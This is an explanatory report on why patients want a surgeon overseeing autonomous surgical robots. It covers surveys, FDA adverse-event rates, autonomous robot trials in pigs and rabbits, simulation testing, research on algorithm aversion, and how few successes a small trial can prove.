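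Control over decisions matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Dutch respondents preferred the supervising surgeon, who directs none of the robot's movements, to the remote surgeon, who directs every one. Still, willingness fell when the robot took over, even though the surgeon stayed in the room. The Nashville patients interviewed by Wu and colleagues expected their surgeon to stay involved even when a robot did the work, and one said she would ride in an autonomous car but wanted a human "making the final decision" in surgery. In experiments outside medicine, people are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers a little.

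The idea that people value a surgeon who can rescue them fits the Dutch results better. Lemmens told respondents that the supervising surgeon was "ready to intervene if needed". Unlike a remote surgeon, a surgeon in the room can operate by hand if the robot stops, and the description of remote surgery mentioned a skilled medical team but no second surgeon.

However, a preference for human contact would produce the same ranking, since a surgeon in another city may be someone the patient has never met. Lemmens cites a 2016 survey by Boys and colleagues in which many people preferred a less experienced local surgeon they knew to a remote expert they had never met. The two surgeons differed in both distance and familiarity, so we can't tell which difference people cared about. When patients in Wu and colleagues' study explained why surgeons should have control, they cited empathy and personal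 connection as well as training and experience.

Contact with the surgeon may not matter much during the operation itself, when the patient is usually unconscious. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026), 70% of 300 clinic patients feared that AI could erode the relationship between surgeon and patient. But 58% of them were receptive to robot-assisted surgery, while only 35% were comfortable with AI chatbots. They seem to have been more worried about losing the conversations before and after surgery. In Nashville, about a third of the patients wanted the robot to have a high level of control over "considering patient preferences", which would be surprising if they mainly valued human contact.

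People want someone to be held accountable for harm. Two-thirds of Jain and Fosch-Villaronga's respondents wanted doctors and hospitals to remain liable when they use autonomous robots, and 89% wanted manufacturers held responsible for technical faults. Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, asked 2,191 people who was most to blame in several hypothetical cases. In one, a robot replaced a hip independently and the patient ended up in worse pain. The surgeon had recommended the operation and supervised it without intervening, and 46% of respondents blamed the surgeon.

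Neither survey shows that accountability makes people more willing to have the operation. In the Dutch results, willingness varied by a full point even though every version had an identifiable surgeon who could be held to account, which suggests that accountability doesn't explain the differences there. It could still be a minimum condition that people take for granted until it is missing. A researcher could test this by offering people an unattended robot and a hospital that accepts full liability for it, but none of these studies did.

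The main reason people want a surgeon's oversight seems most likely to be that the surgeon could rescue them if something went wrong, with control over decisions second. The wish for rescue explains the Dutch ranking and matches the Nashville patients' worry about a surgeon who cannot take over. But this conclusion rests largely on one comparison between two hypothetical hip operations, and a preference for a familiar surgeon could explain part of the result.

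### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to vary only the availability of a standby surgeon while keeping the robot's performance the same. The closest thing to evidence is in *Robotic-assisted surgery in Egypt* (2025), where 71 of 539 patients mistakenly thought that robotic surgery already means a robot operating while a trained surgeon stands by. Of those 71, 15% wanted robotic surgery, compared with 20% of all the patients. The difference amounts to three or four people, and the patients who held this belief may have differed in other ways, so it shows very little and doesn't suggest that the idea of a standby surgeon is enough to win people over.

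Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026) have planned a study that offers a good model for a proper test. They published the plan, *From Assistance to Autonomy*, in September 2026, before collecting the main data. They aim to have 300 Romanian adults read four descriptions of AI planning an operation on the face, ranging from analysing scans to drawing up a plan that the surgeon rarely changes. Each description ends by stating who decides on the final plan. The researchers will balance the order of the descriptions so that tired or bored respondents don't distort the comparison. They will also ask separately how much control the AI seemed to have and how technically sophisticated it seemed, to help distinguish reactions to its control from reactions to its sophistication.

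An experiment on standby could use most of this design. Every participant would read about the same autonomous robot removing a gallbladder in the same hospital. Only the surgeon's availability would vary: watching in the room, on call in the building and able to start within ten minutes, available through a remote console, or absent, with a plan to transfer the patient. Each person should probably see one version. People who see all four will notice what the researchers are varying and, like the Dutch respondents with their technician, may favour the extra person simply because the comparison draws attention to that difference.

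The difficult part is keeping the robot's performance fixed. If the researchers say only that the robot succeeds in 99% of operations, participants will reasonably assume that a standby surgeon would save some of the remaining 1%, and their answers will reflect the better odds. So the researchers should tell half the participants only the robot's success rate, and the other half the final risk of serious harm after any rescues by the surgeon. That risk should be identical in all four versions. If the second group still prefers to have a surgeon nearby, they want something besides a lower risk, or they don't believe the number.

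The same design could separate the motives. Some participants could read that they had met the standby surgeon the day before, and others that the surgeon was a stranger. Other versions could say that the surgeon had approved the plan in advance, or that the hospital accepted full liability. The researchers would need about 350 people in each group being compared to detect a rise in willingness from 60% to 70%, a feasible number for an online survey.

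Ideally, researchers would then repeat the study with patients who are waiting for an operation, and ask whether they would wait three more months or travel four hours to have a surgeon on standby. This would be more informative than asking only whether they want a surgeon there, because nearly everyone accepts a safeguard that requires no sacrifice.

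## How often do robot operations go wrong, and can a robot recover by itself?

Operations with surgeon-controlled robots rarely lead to a report of harm. Reports to the FDA from 2015 to mid-2025 describe an injury in about one da Vinci operation in 1,800 and a conversion to another surgical method in about one in 4,600. The true rates are almost certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much. Robots that work by themselves can recover from small slips, such as a clip applier that misses its target. Serious bleeding is much harder for them to handle, and the most relevant test so far used pig spleens on a laboratory bench.

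### What the reports add up to

The FDA keeps reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Between January 2015 and June 2025, the agency received 66,651 reports about da Vinci systems, which surgeons used for an estimated 15.9 million operations in that period. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 operations. Most of the reports were about malfunctions.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites Intuitive's own count of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, which makes it easier to picture these rates as yearly cases.

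| Reported event | Per 100,000 operations | Roughly one in | Cases in 2025 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 362 | 280 | 11,400 |
| Injury | 55.2 | 1,800 | 1,740 |
| Conversion | 21.8 | 4,600 | 690 |
| Death | 3.1 | 32,000 | 98 |
| Operation called off | 2.1 | 48,000 | 66 |

The last column assumes that the average rates of the past decade still held in 2025. Some rows overlap, because a broken instrument that forces a conversion counts in both rows. At these rates, hospitals worldwide would report about two conversions a day and a death every three or four days, though the robot didn't necessarily cause these deaths.

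In 2016, Alemzadeh and colleagues published a study of the same database covering 2000 to 2013. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, they found 10,624 reports for about 1.75 million operations, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. From 2007 onwards, injuries and deaths together averaged 83 per 100,000 operations, compared with 58 in the newer figure.

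Robotic surgery may well have become safer in the meantime, as surgeons gained experience and the machines improved. But the rate would also fall if people reported fewer of the events, or if easier operations made up a larger share of the total. The type of operation matters a lot. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 233 adverse events per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, and head and neck surgery, compared with 106 in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used the robot most.

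### Why nobody knows the true rate

*Device Failures and Adverse Events Associated With Rhinolaryngoscopes*, a study of endoscopes for the nose and throat, explains that manufacturers and hospitals have to file these reports, while doctors and patients can choose whether to. But a hospital's report still depends on someone there suspecting that the device played a part and filling in the form. If a camera picture disappears for ten seconds and comes back, most teams will probably carry on without reporting it.

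Other features of the database raise the count. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. A report may also concern a device that staff found faulty before using it on a patient, according to *Food and Drug Administration Database Secondary Analysis*, a study of instruments for operating inside the womb.

The number of operations is also uncertain. The estimate of 15.9 million appears to cover the whole world, but hospitals outside the United States have no duty to report to the FDA, so the rate for American hospitals alone is probably higher than the rate in the table.

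The reports also don't establish what caused the harm. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* gives two examples from the database. In one, the endoscope's lens was broken before the operation began, and nobody was hurt. In the other, the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died. Both count as da Vinci reports, although only the first involved faulty equipment.

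Hospitals find far more malfunctions when they record their own. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 womb removals in Lithuania and Austria with another surgeon-controlled robot, the Senhance. Staff documented a malfunction in 3.4% of them, about nine times the rate in the da Vinci reports. Most were in the console, monitor or camera. Staff also noted limited arm motion in 25% of operations and collisions in 8%. One of the two hospitals recorded most of these limitations and collisions.

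If da Vinci robots malfunctioned at that rate, there would have been about 107,000 malfunctions in 2025 instead of 11,400. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates from ten faults in one robot to millions of operations with another. But the gap is so large that a patient who asks how often the robot breaks down should probably hear the hospital's own figure as well as the FDA's.

### Was it the machine or the patient?

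A team may convert because the robot has failed, or because the patient's body has made the operation too difficult even though the robot is working. The FDA's conversion figure mostly covers robot failures, because a surgeon who switches to open surgery after finding dense scar tissue or heavy bleeding has no faulty device to report. So one in 4,600 is closer to the rate of conversions caused by the machine, and the rate for all causes must be higher.

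The most common machine faults in Alemzadeh and colleagues' reports were pieces of burnt or broken instruments falling into the patient (14.7%), electrical sparks (10.5%) and instruments moving or switching on unintentionally (8.6%). System and software errors accounted for 5%, and problems with the picture for 2.6%. About one report in ten described an interrupted operation. The team restarted the system in 3.1% of all reports, converted in 7.3% and rescheduled in 2.5%. These figures add up to more than the total for interruptions, presumably because some teams restarted the robot and then had to convert.

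A restart can take several minutes. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian used an experimental robot to separate part of a live pig's gallbladder from the surrounding tissue. The robot's arms stopped sending position data, and getting them working again took 3.7 minutes and a software restart. If an artery had been bleeding then, someone would have had to control the bleeding by hand.

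Some cases don't fit either category. One of the 295 Senhance patients had a severe bladder injury and needed open surgery, and the researchers judged that the robot had probably contributed. A surgeon was steering the instruments, so the machine, the anatomy and the surgeon's handling may all have contributed.

Robots that operate on bone usually fail in different ways. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) examined reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021 and found that 56% of the events were hardware failures during the operation. *Spine robots' hidden costs*, in Becker's Spine Review, describes a January 2026 study of 1,346 reports on two spine robots. Two-thirds of the reported complications were problems of precision, and the mean delay was 58 minutes. Surgeons gave up on the robot in 34% of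 the operations with a reported problem, which are far fewer than all robotic spine operations.

### When the software misleads the surgeon

Some surgical software guides the surgeon but doesn't move anything itself. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, examines injuries linked to AI-equipped medical devices. Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021.

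In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

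Both stroke patients sued, and one lawsuit claims that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries, and that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

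The increase from 8 reports to more than 100 doesn't show that the injury rate rose, because the second period was longer, the number of operations in each period is unknown, and people may be quicker to report a device once it has a reputation for trouble. The increase is a good reason to investigate the software, but it doesn't establish that the AI caused the injuries.

The same caution applies to other devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of devices with AI. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and said that its device had missed only one and that no patient was harmed. The evidence on recalls is firmer. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices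 to 182 recalls and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

In the two stroke cases, a surgeon was holding the instruments. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, a second surgeon relying on the same display would probably have missed the danger too.

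### Eight pig gallbladders

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, which Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *SRT-H*, is the best-known robot to carry out a series of surgical steps by itself. Its software controls a da Vinci robot in place of the surgeon at the console, and it clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body.

The software has two levels. The upper level plans in words. Every three seconds, it uses the five latest pictures from the endoscope to produce an instruction for the next step, such as "grab gallbladder". It also produces an instruction for a small correction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that indicates whether a correction is needed. The lower level receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on, and the instruction for the next step otherwise. It uses this instruction and pictures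 from the endoscope and the robot's wrist cameras to generate about two seconds of arm movement. A surgeon can step in by giving a correction in ordinary language.

Both levels learned by imitating recordings of people operating the robot on pig organs outside the body. The researchers also deliberately put the robot into failed positions, such as with the gripper just missing its target, and recorded the recovery. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports roughly 16,000 labelled clips from 34 organs, or about 17 hours of recordings.

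The robot then operated on eight gallbladders that had not been used in its training and completed all 17 steps on each. People still loaded new clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would, while the robot paused. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but was about 41% slower.

Recovery matters because a small chance of failure at each step adds up over an operation. If each of 17 steps succeeded 97% of the time and the robot never retried, it would finish only about 60% of operations. If it also caught and repaired nine in ten of its failures, it would finish about 95%. The planner's actual accuracy was 97% for the next step and 95% for whether a correction was needed, but only 70% for which correction to make. It could tolerate some mistakes because it produced a new instruction three seconds later.

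The project page shows three of these recoveries. In one, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to one. In another, the applier overshoots the tube, and in the third, the gripper fails to grasp the gallbladder. All three errors are visible on camera and can be undone by the next movement. Kim and colleagues aimed to handle "small, non-critical mistakes", and they succeeded. A clip closed on the wrong duct is a different problem, because the planner would have to detect that it had chosen the wrong duct.

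Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot coped when researchers tested it with some surprises, changing its starting position and adding blood-like dye. But the dye changed only the colour of the scene, while real bleeding can cover a vessel faster than suction can clear it. The organs also didn't move with breathing, and nothing else in the body could go wrong.

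Clipping and cutting are only part of the operation. The surgeon first has to free the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue and identify each, and afterwards has to detach the gallbladder from the liver. Much of the danger lies in identifying the duct. Eight successes in a row are also too few to rule out a worrying failure rate. Axel Krieger, who leads the work, told Science Friday that the surgeon would be a supervisor who could always stop the robot and finish the operation manually.

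### From dead organs to live animals

Robots had already done individual tasks in live animals. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, stitched intestines together in live pigs, guided by markers on the tissue. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its software pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal.

On 24 December 2025, Shanghai MicroPort MedBot's Toumai robot operated on the gallbladder and bile ducts of a 30 kg pig without human intervention, according to News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. The robot completed 88% of the procedure at the first attempt, then corrected itself to finish the rest. Quast's *No Hands on Deck* adds that the company trained the software on 23,000 recorded operations and that the robot is not yet approved for use on people.

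The robot recovered by itself in a live animal, which is an advance on the work with eight dead organs. But about an eighth of the procedure went wrong the first time. That would be more worrying if the failed steps were cuts, which a robot can't undo, than if they were missed grasps, which it can repeat with little harm.

In a trial in Seoul, Yee and colleagues attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, and trained a two-armed robot on the recordings. On three of four new rabbits, the robot lifted the appendix and cut it with electric current in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. On the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before the software could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

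However, the surgeon placed the instruments at the start and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The software was supposed to work out the phase from the video, but with the endoscope used that day, its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In an earlier test on a dead rabbit, the software had typically jumped to the final phase, the cut, within about 10 seconds.

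The most important weakness in the trial seems to be that the software lost its place in the operation when the camera changed. Its movements were good enough when a person told it which stage it had reached. But a robot that loses its place in a planned operation is poorly equipped to detect an unplanned event.

Other live-animal work is more specialised. Quast describes ARISE, a Chinese robot that injects drugs into the eye and succeeded in every trial on live animals and on pig eyes outside the body. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports on a robot that controlled the camera throughout whole soft-tissue operations in live trials, while the surgeon did the cutting. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* covers a study, published in July 2026, in which humanoid robots removed pigs' gallbladders. Surgeons steered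 these robots, which were not autonomous.

The closest example in people is probably a spine operation in Virginia, which BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Robot Autopilot Used in World-First Spine Surgery* (2026) describes in the language of a press release. A team of surgeons carried out the operation with a system that has an AI-powered "autopilot" and continuously tracks the position of each vertebra. It's a notable step for bone surgery but has little bearing on whether a robot could handle a torn artery in the abdomen.

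### Can a robot stop the bleeding?

Bleeding is harder for a robot to deal with than a missed grasp, which it can simply try again. Bleeding keeps getting worse while the robot works, and the blood hides its source. In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with another da Vinci robot at Johns Hopkins.

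The researchers pumped warm imitation blood, made from salt water, egg white, glycerol and food dye, through pig spleens outside the body. They included egg white because it sets when heated, as the proteins in blood do. They then cut the spleens to measured depths of up to 3 cm.

One program finds the pooled blood in the camera image and estimates where the wound is. Another tracks the two instruments, and a third detects when they touch the tissue. One arm sucks the blood away, and the other runs a hot hook along the wound to seal it. Under human supervision, the hook covered an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface across seven wounds.

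This is probably the most relevant experiment for patients who worry about bleeding, but it is still very different from an emergency. Covering most of a wound may not stop the bleeding, since the blood may be coming from the part that the hook missed. The software also assumes that the wound lies horizontally across the picture and is roughly oval, and surgeons can't count on either.

Fan and colleagues list four ways to control bleeding: suction, sealing with heat, packing the wound, and tying or clipping the vessel. Their robot does the first two, and they say that packing and tying remain largely unautomated. If a clip slips off the artery to the gallbladder, the surgeon will usually want to clip it again. A robot can clip a vessel it can see, as SRT-H did, but to find and clip the cut end under a pool of blood, it would have to combine skills that researchers have so far mostly tested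 separately.

### Rehearsing rare events in simulation

Engineers can't ethically cause accidents such as torn arteries in patients to train a robot, and they can't wait for enough of them to happen during robot operations. Recordings of ordinary operations don't provide enough examples either. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, developers typically train surgical AI on only dozens of cases, so a rare complication may not appear in any of them.

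One approach is to test the robot's software in a simulated operating room. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes a method that Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, explained at a conference in November 2026. His group makes a three-dimensional copy of a real room from recordings and renders it from the positions of the robot's cameras. The researchers can then run the same task many times under different conditions, choose the best version of the software and try it on a real robot in a mock operating room.

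His example was a humanoid robot clearing away bottles after an operation, which is very different from surgery. He also showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, and his argument about testing applies to both. When a robot follows a fixed plan, as in some eye and bone operations, testers can check how accurately and consistently it follows the plan. When it chooses its own next move, they also have to test it across the range of anatomy, rooms and situations it will face.

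Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their software in a simulated rabbit abdomen, counting how often the robot pushed so hard that its instrument shifted more than 10 mm from the entry point. One version imitated the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately than another but made this dangerous error in 69% of simulated attempts, against 6% for the other, so choosing between them by accuracy of imitation alone would have meant picking the more dangerous one.

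The version they chose made the error in 3 of 16 simulated attempts, but never on dead or live rabbits. So the simulator was useful for comparing designs but didn't predict how often the real robot would fail. It also could assess only the steps leading up to the cut, not the cut itself.

Soft tissue is hard to simulate because it stretches, tears and bleeds. Some researchers therefore use AI to generate video of what would happen next, instead of calculating the physics. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), people scored simulated attempts at clipping and cutting the gallbladder's duct, and counted an attempt as a failure if impossible physics in the video affected the result. This rule is sensible, but it means the simulator caused some of the failures, not the robot.

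Changing the lighting or moving a bottle is easy in a simulator, and such tests can show whether a robot depends too heavily on familiar surroundings. A torn artery is much harder to simulate realistically. If the simulated blood flows too slowly or the vessel holds a clip too easily, the robot may pass the test and still fail in a patient.

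## Why do good success rates often fail to reassure?

People can think that robotic surgery gives better results and still not want it. Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of the public believed that robot-assisted surgery had better outcomes, but 55% preferred conventional surgery. Psychologists have found several reasons for this kind of reluctance, including that people lose confidence in a machine after seeing it make a mistake and that many believe their own case is too unusual for it. Some of the reluctance is reasonable, because a good average is weak evidence of how a robot will cope with a rare emergency.

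### What the 72% had in mind

The survey ran online from July to September 2014. Wu and colleagues report 727 respondents, but the number in the survey's abstract is 747. Nearly all were American, and over half had a background in health care, so they were not typical of the public.

The 72% said that robotic surgery was safer, faster and less painful, or that it offered better results. A person could expect a quicker, less painful operation without believing that a robot makes a disaster less likely. The conventional operation in the question was keyhole surgery, which also leaves small scars. The two percentages therefore conflict less than they seem to. Even so, 72% and 55% add up to 127%, so at least 27% of respondents must have seen some advantage in the robot and still preferred to do without it.

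The gap between seeing advantages in robotic surgery and choosing it came from people who were not doctors. Of these, 78% saw advantages, but only 49% would have chosen it for themselves. Among physicians, 30% saw advantages and 30% would have chosen it, though these may not be the same people. Perhaps laypeople readily believe what they have heard about an advanced machine's advantages, but become more careful when deciding about their own bodies.

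Patients also seem to treat accuracy and safety as separate matters. Watkins and colleagues surveyed spine patients in Los Angeles, and 65% thought a robot would make the operation more accurate. When asked about safety, 49 of 115 chose the midpoint of the scale, 34 chose one side and 32 chose the other. In the Emirates, Elhadi and colleagues found that believing robotic surgery to be safe was the strongest predictor of preferring it, after adjusting for other factors. Many respondents thought the robot was more precise, but only about a third thought it was safe. If patients take a success rate as a measure of precision, it won't do much to ease their fear of what happens when the plan fails.

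### One mistake by a machine

The best-known explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, demonstrated it in five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. In the other two, participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers.

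Four of the experiments followed the same plan. Some participants first saw how the model performed, some saw how a human performed, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine a cash bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger. (The remaining experiment showed everybody both performances and varied the payment rule.)

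The model outperformed people in every experiment. In the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. People who saw both perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it win. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at those who had seen the model win, willingness to bet on it clearly dropped in three of the four experiments, and the drop in the other could have been chance.

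Participants judged similar errors differently depending on who made them. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model, on a 1-to-5 scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen nothing and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model perform. Confidence in human forecasts fell much less, from 2.70 to 2.47, after people had seen only their own errors, which were larger, and that fall could have been due to chance. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites later research in which people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans, however serious the error was.

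Hardly any patients have watched a surgical robot fail, and in these experiments most people who knew nothing about the model's record were happy to use it. So algorithm aversion in this strict sense can't explain the attitudes of the 2014 respondents, most of whom had no experience of robots. It is more useful for predicting how people would react to a widely reported accident, or how a patient would react after a bad experience. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants gave a poor experience with robotic surgery as a reason for their reservations, and others gave a good one as a reason for being willing.

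More recent work has also narrowed the claim. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a 2025 conference abstract, covers experiments in which people receive advice from a human or an algorithm and then decide for themselves. Most of these have found either no difference or a preference for the algorithm's advice. Participants may be relaxed about where the advice comes from because they have the final say, which a patient under general anaesthetic does not.

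### A small amount of control

A second set of experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), examined the importance of having the final word. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, again with a model to help. This time the researchers told them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, without showing them the model fail.

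In the first experiment, with 288 participants, only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use them. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule half of the forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| What participants could do with the model's forecast | Share who chose the model |
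|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Adjust it by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Adjust it by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust it by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, but being allowed to make it persuaded almost as many people as being allowed an adjustment five times as large. In a third experiment, people who could make changes were also more likely to believe the model was better than they were, although the model was the same.

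Being able to adjust the model was harmless and even profitable for the forecasters, since it led them to rely on a model that was better than they were. The same effect is a concern in surgery, where a surgeon with a stop button may reassure patients almost as well as one who could rescue them, even if the button is nearly useless in an emergency. The comparison is loose, because the participants made the adjustments themselves, while a patient has to leave them to the surgeon. Still, it gives a reason not to treat patients' comfort with an arrangement as evidence that it works.

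The low acceptance of the fixed model is awkward for hospitals that want to be open about their results, because reporting a 99% success rate also means telling patients that the robot fails once in a hundred operations. The experiments show that people can be wary of a machine without seeing it fail. But they can't show how much the disclosure itself put people off, because Dietvorst and colleagues didn't include a group who heard nothing about the model's errors.

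### "My case is different"

A patient can accept that a robot succeeds 99 times in 100 and still expect their own operation to be the one that fails. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) uses the term "uniqueness neglect" for the underlying concern that a machine will overlook what is particular about one's own case. The British respondent who thought that a robot would use the same setting for everyone had a similar concern.

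In a series of experiments, people considered medical care from a human or from an equally capable machine. They were less likely to use the machine, and they would pay more to switch from it to a human than to switch the other way. Three of the experiments varied how well each provider performed. Participants compared provider X, always a human, with provider Y, either another human or a computer. They rated their preference from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference. One version concerned surgery to implant a pacemaker and gave each provider's complication rate.

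Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted the machine even when it performed better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, disagreed after re-examining the published averages. For the pacemaker, the average preference was 5.25 when the machine was slightly better than the human and 5.48 when it was much better. Both averages were on the machine's side of the scale, as were those for skin-cancer screening and emergency triage. People favoured a superior machine, though less strongly than they favoured a superior human.

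In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) said they had never claimed that people always reject machines. They think people weigh a dislike of machines against performance and price. In another of their experiments, participants chose among human and automated providers that differed in accuracy and price, and whether the provider was human mattered slightly more than accuracy. But that ranking depends heavily on the options offered. Accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range would probably have made it matter more.

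Pezzo and Beckstead seem to have the stronger argument about the data, and the reply more or less concedes this. A clear, direct comparison can overcome the reluctance, but patients rarely get one. They hear that the robot is very good but get no figure for the surgeon who would otherwise operate, so they have nothing to weigh against their dislike.

An experiment described by NEJM Clinician had a similar result. Researchers asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system had diagnosed their rash, showed them two versions of the visit and asked which they trusted more. The versions differed in whether a clinician was present, how the system performed compared with clinicians, who had vetted it and what data it had learned from. Ana Bracic, discussing what appears to be the same study with EndoAI (2026), said she was surprised that performance mattered most. However, trusting an AI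 system with a rash is easier than trusting one with surgery, because a patient who doubts the diagnosis can still get a second opinion, which is impossible halfway through an operation.

Two of Longoni and colleagues' results are directly relevant to surgical robots. The reluctance disappeared when the machine tailored its care to the individual, and also when a human oversaw its decisions. One of the Nashville patients, a 53-year-old man, had come to the first idea on his own. He liked the idea of a robot that would compare his case with tens of thousands of earlier ones and allow for his age, weight and other conditions, with a physician reviewing the result. He thought a machine that had learned from many patients was more likely to detect what was unusual about him.

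People may also be too confident that a human doctor will notice something unexpected. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, reported in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people had trouble understanding a machine's decisions, but also overestimated how well they understood a doctor's. Few patients could explain how a surgeon tells the bile duct from the duct next to it, but this doesn't trouble them because they assume that someone who has trained for years will know.

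### What eight successes can prove

People can fail to appreciate a good success rate, but they may also be right not to trust it. The simplest reason is that the rate may be based on too few operations.

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, succeeded on eight out of eight pig gallbladders. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, because 0.69 to the eighth power is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to 31%. The 31% is a limit on how bad the robot could plausibly be, rather than an estimate of how often it fails.

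The same calculation gives the length of the unbroken run needed to rule out a particular failure rate.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Successes needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 31% | 8 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one case fails, the number of cases needed rises from 299 to 473. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the patients to whom the result will apply. Pig organs on a bench don't bleed or breathe, so even 299 successes on them wouldn't settle how often the robot would fail in living patients. The problem is harder to notice in hospitals, where surgeons trying out a new robot sensibly start with straightforward cases, and the success rate they publish describes those patients.

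Showing that a robot can handle rare emergencies takes far more operations than showing that it usually succeeds. Suppose serious bleeding occurs in one gallbladder operation in 200 (an invented figure). A run of 299 operations would contain one or two such emergencies on average, with about a 22% chance of containing none. The robot could therefore have a perfect record without ever facing the event patients fear. To show that it fails in fewer than 10% of these emergencies, engineers would need to see it handle 29 in a row, which would take about 5,800 operations.

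In Nashville, 70% of participants wanted to know how many times the robot had performed the operation. That's a good question, but given these figures, a better one may be how many times something has gone seriously wrong and how those operations ended.

### Two surgeons with the same average

A large number of operations solves the first problem but leaves another. Two imaginary surgeons have each done 1,000 operations, of which 980 were routine and 20 turned into emergencies. Surgeon A is a little clumsy in routine work but excellent in a crisis. Surgeon B rarely makes mistakes in routine work but copes badly with unexpected events.

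| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seriously harmed in 980 routine operations | 10 | 2 |
| Patients seriously harmed in 20 emergencies | 2 | 10 |
| Overall rate of serious harm | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Risk for a patient with a 1 in 200 chance of an emergency | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Risk for a patient with a 1 in 4 chance of an emergency | 3.3% | 12.7% |

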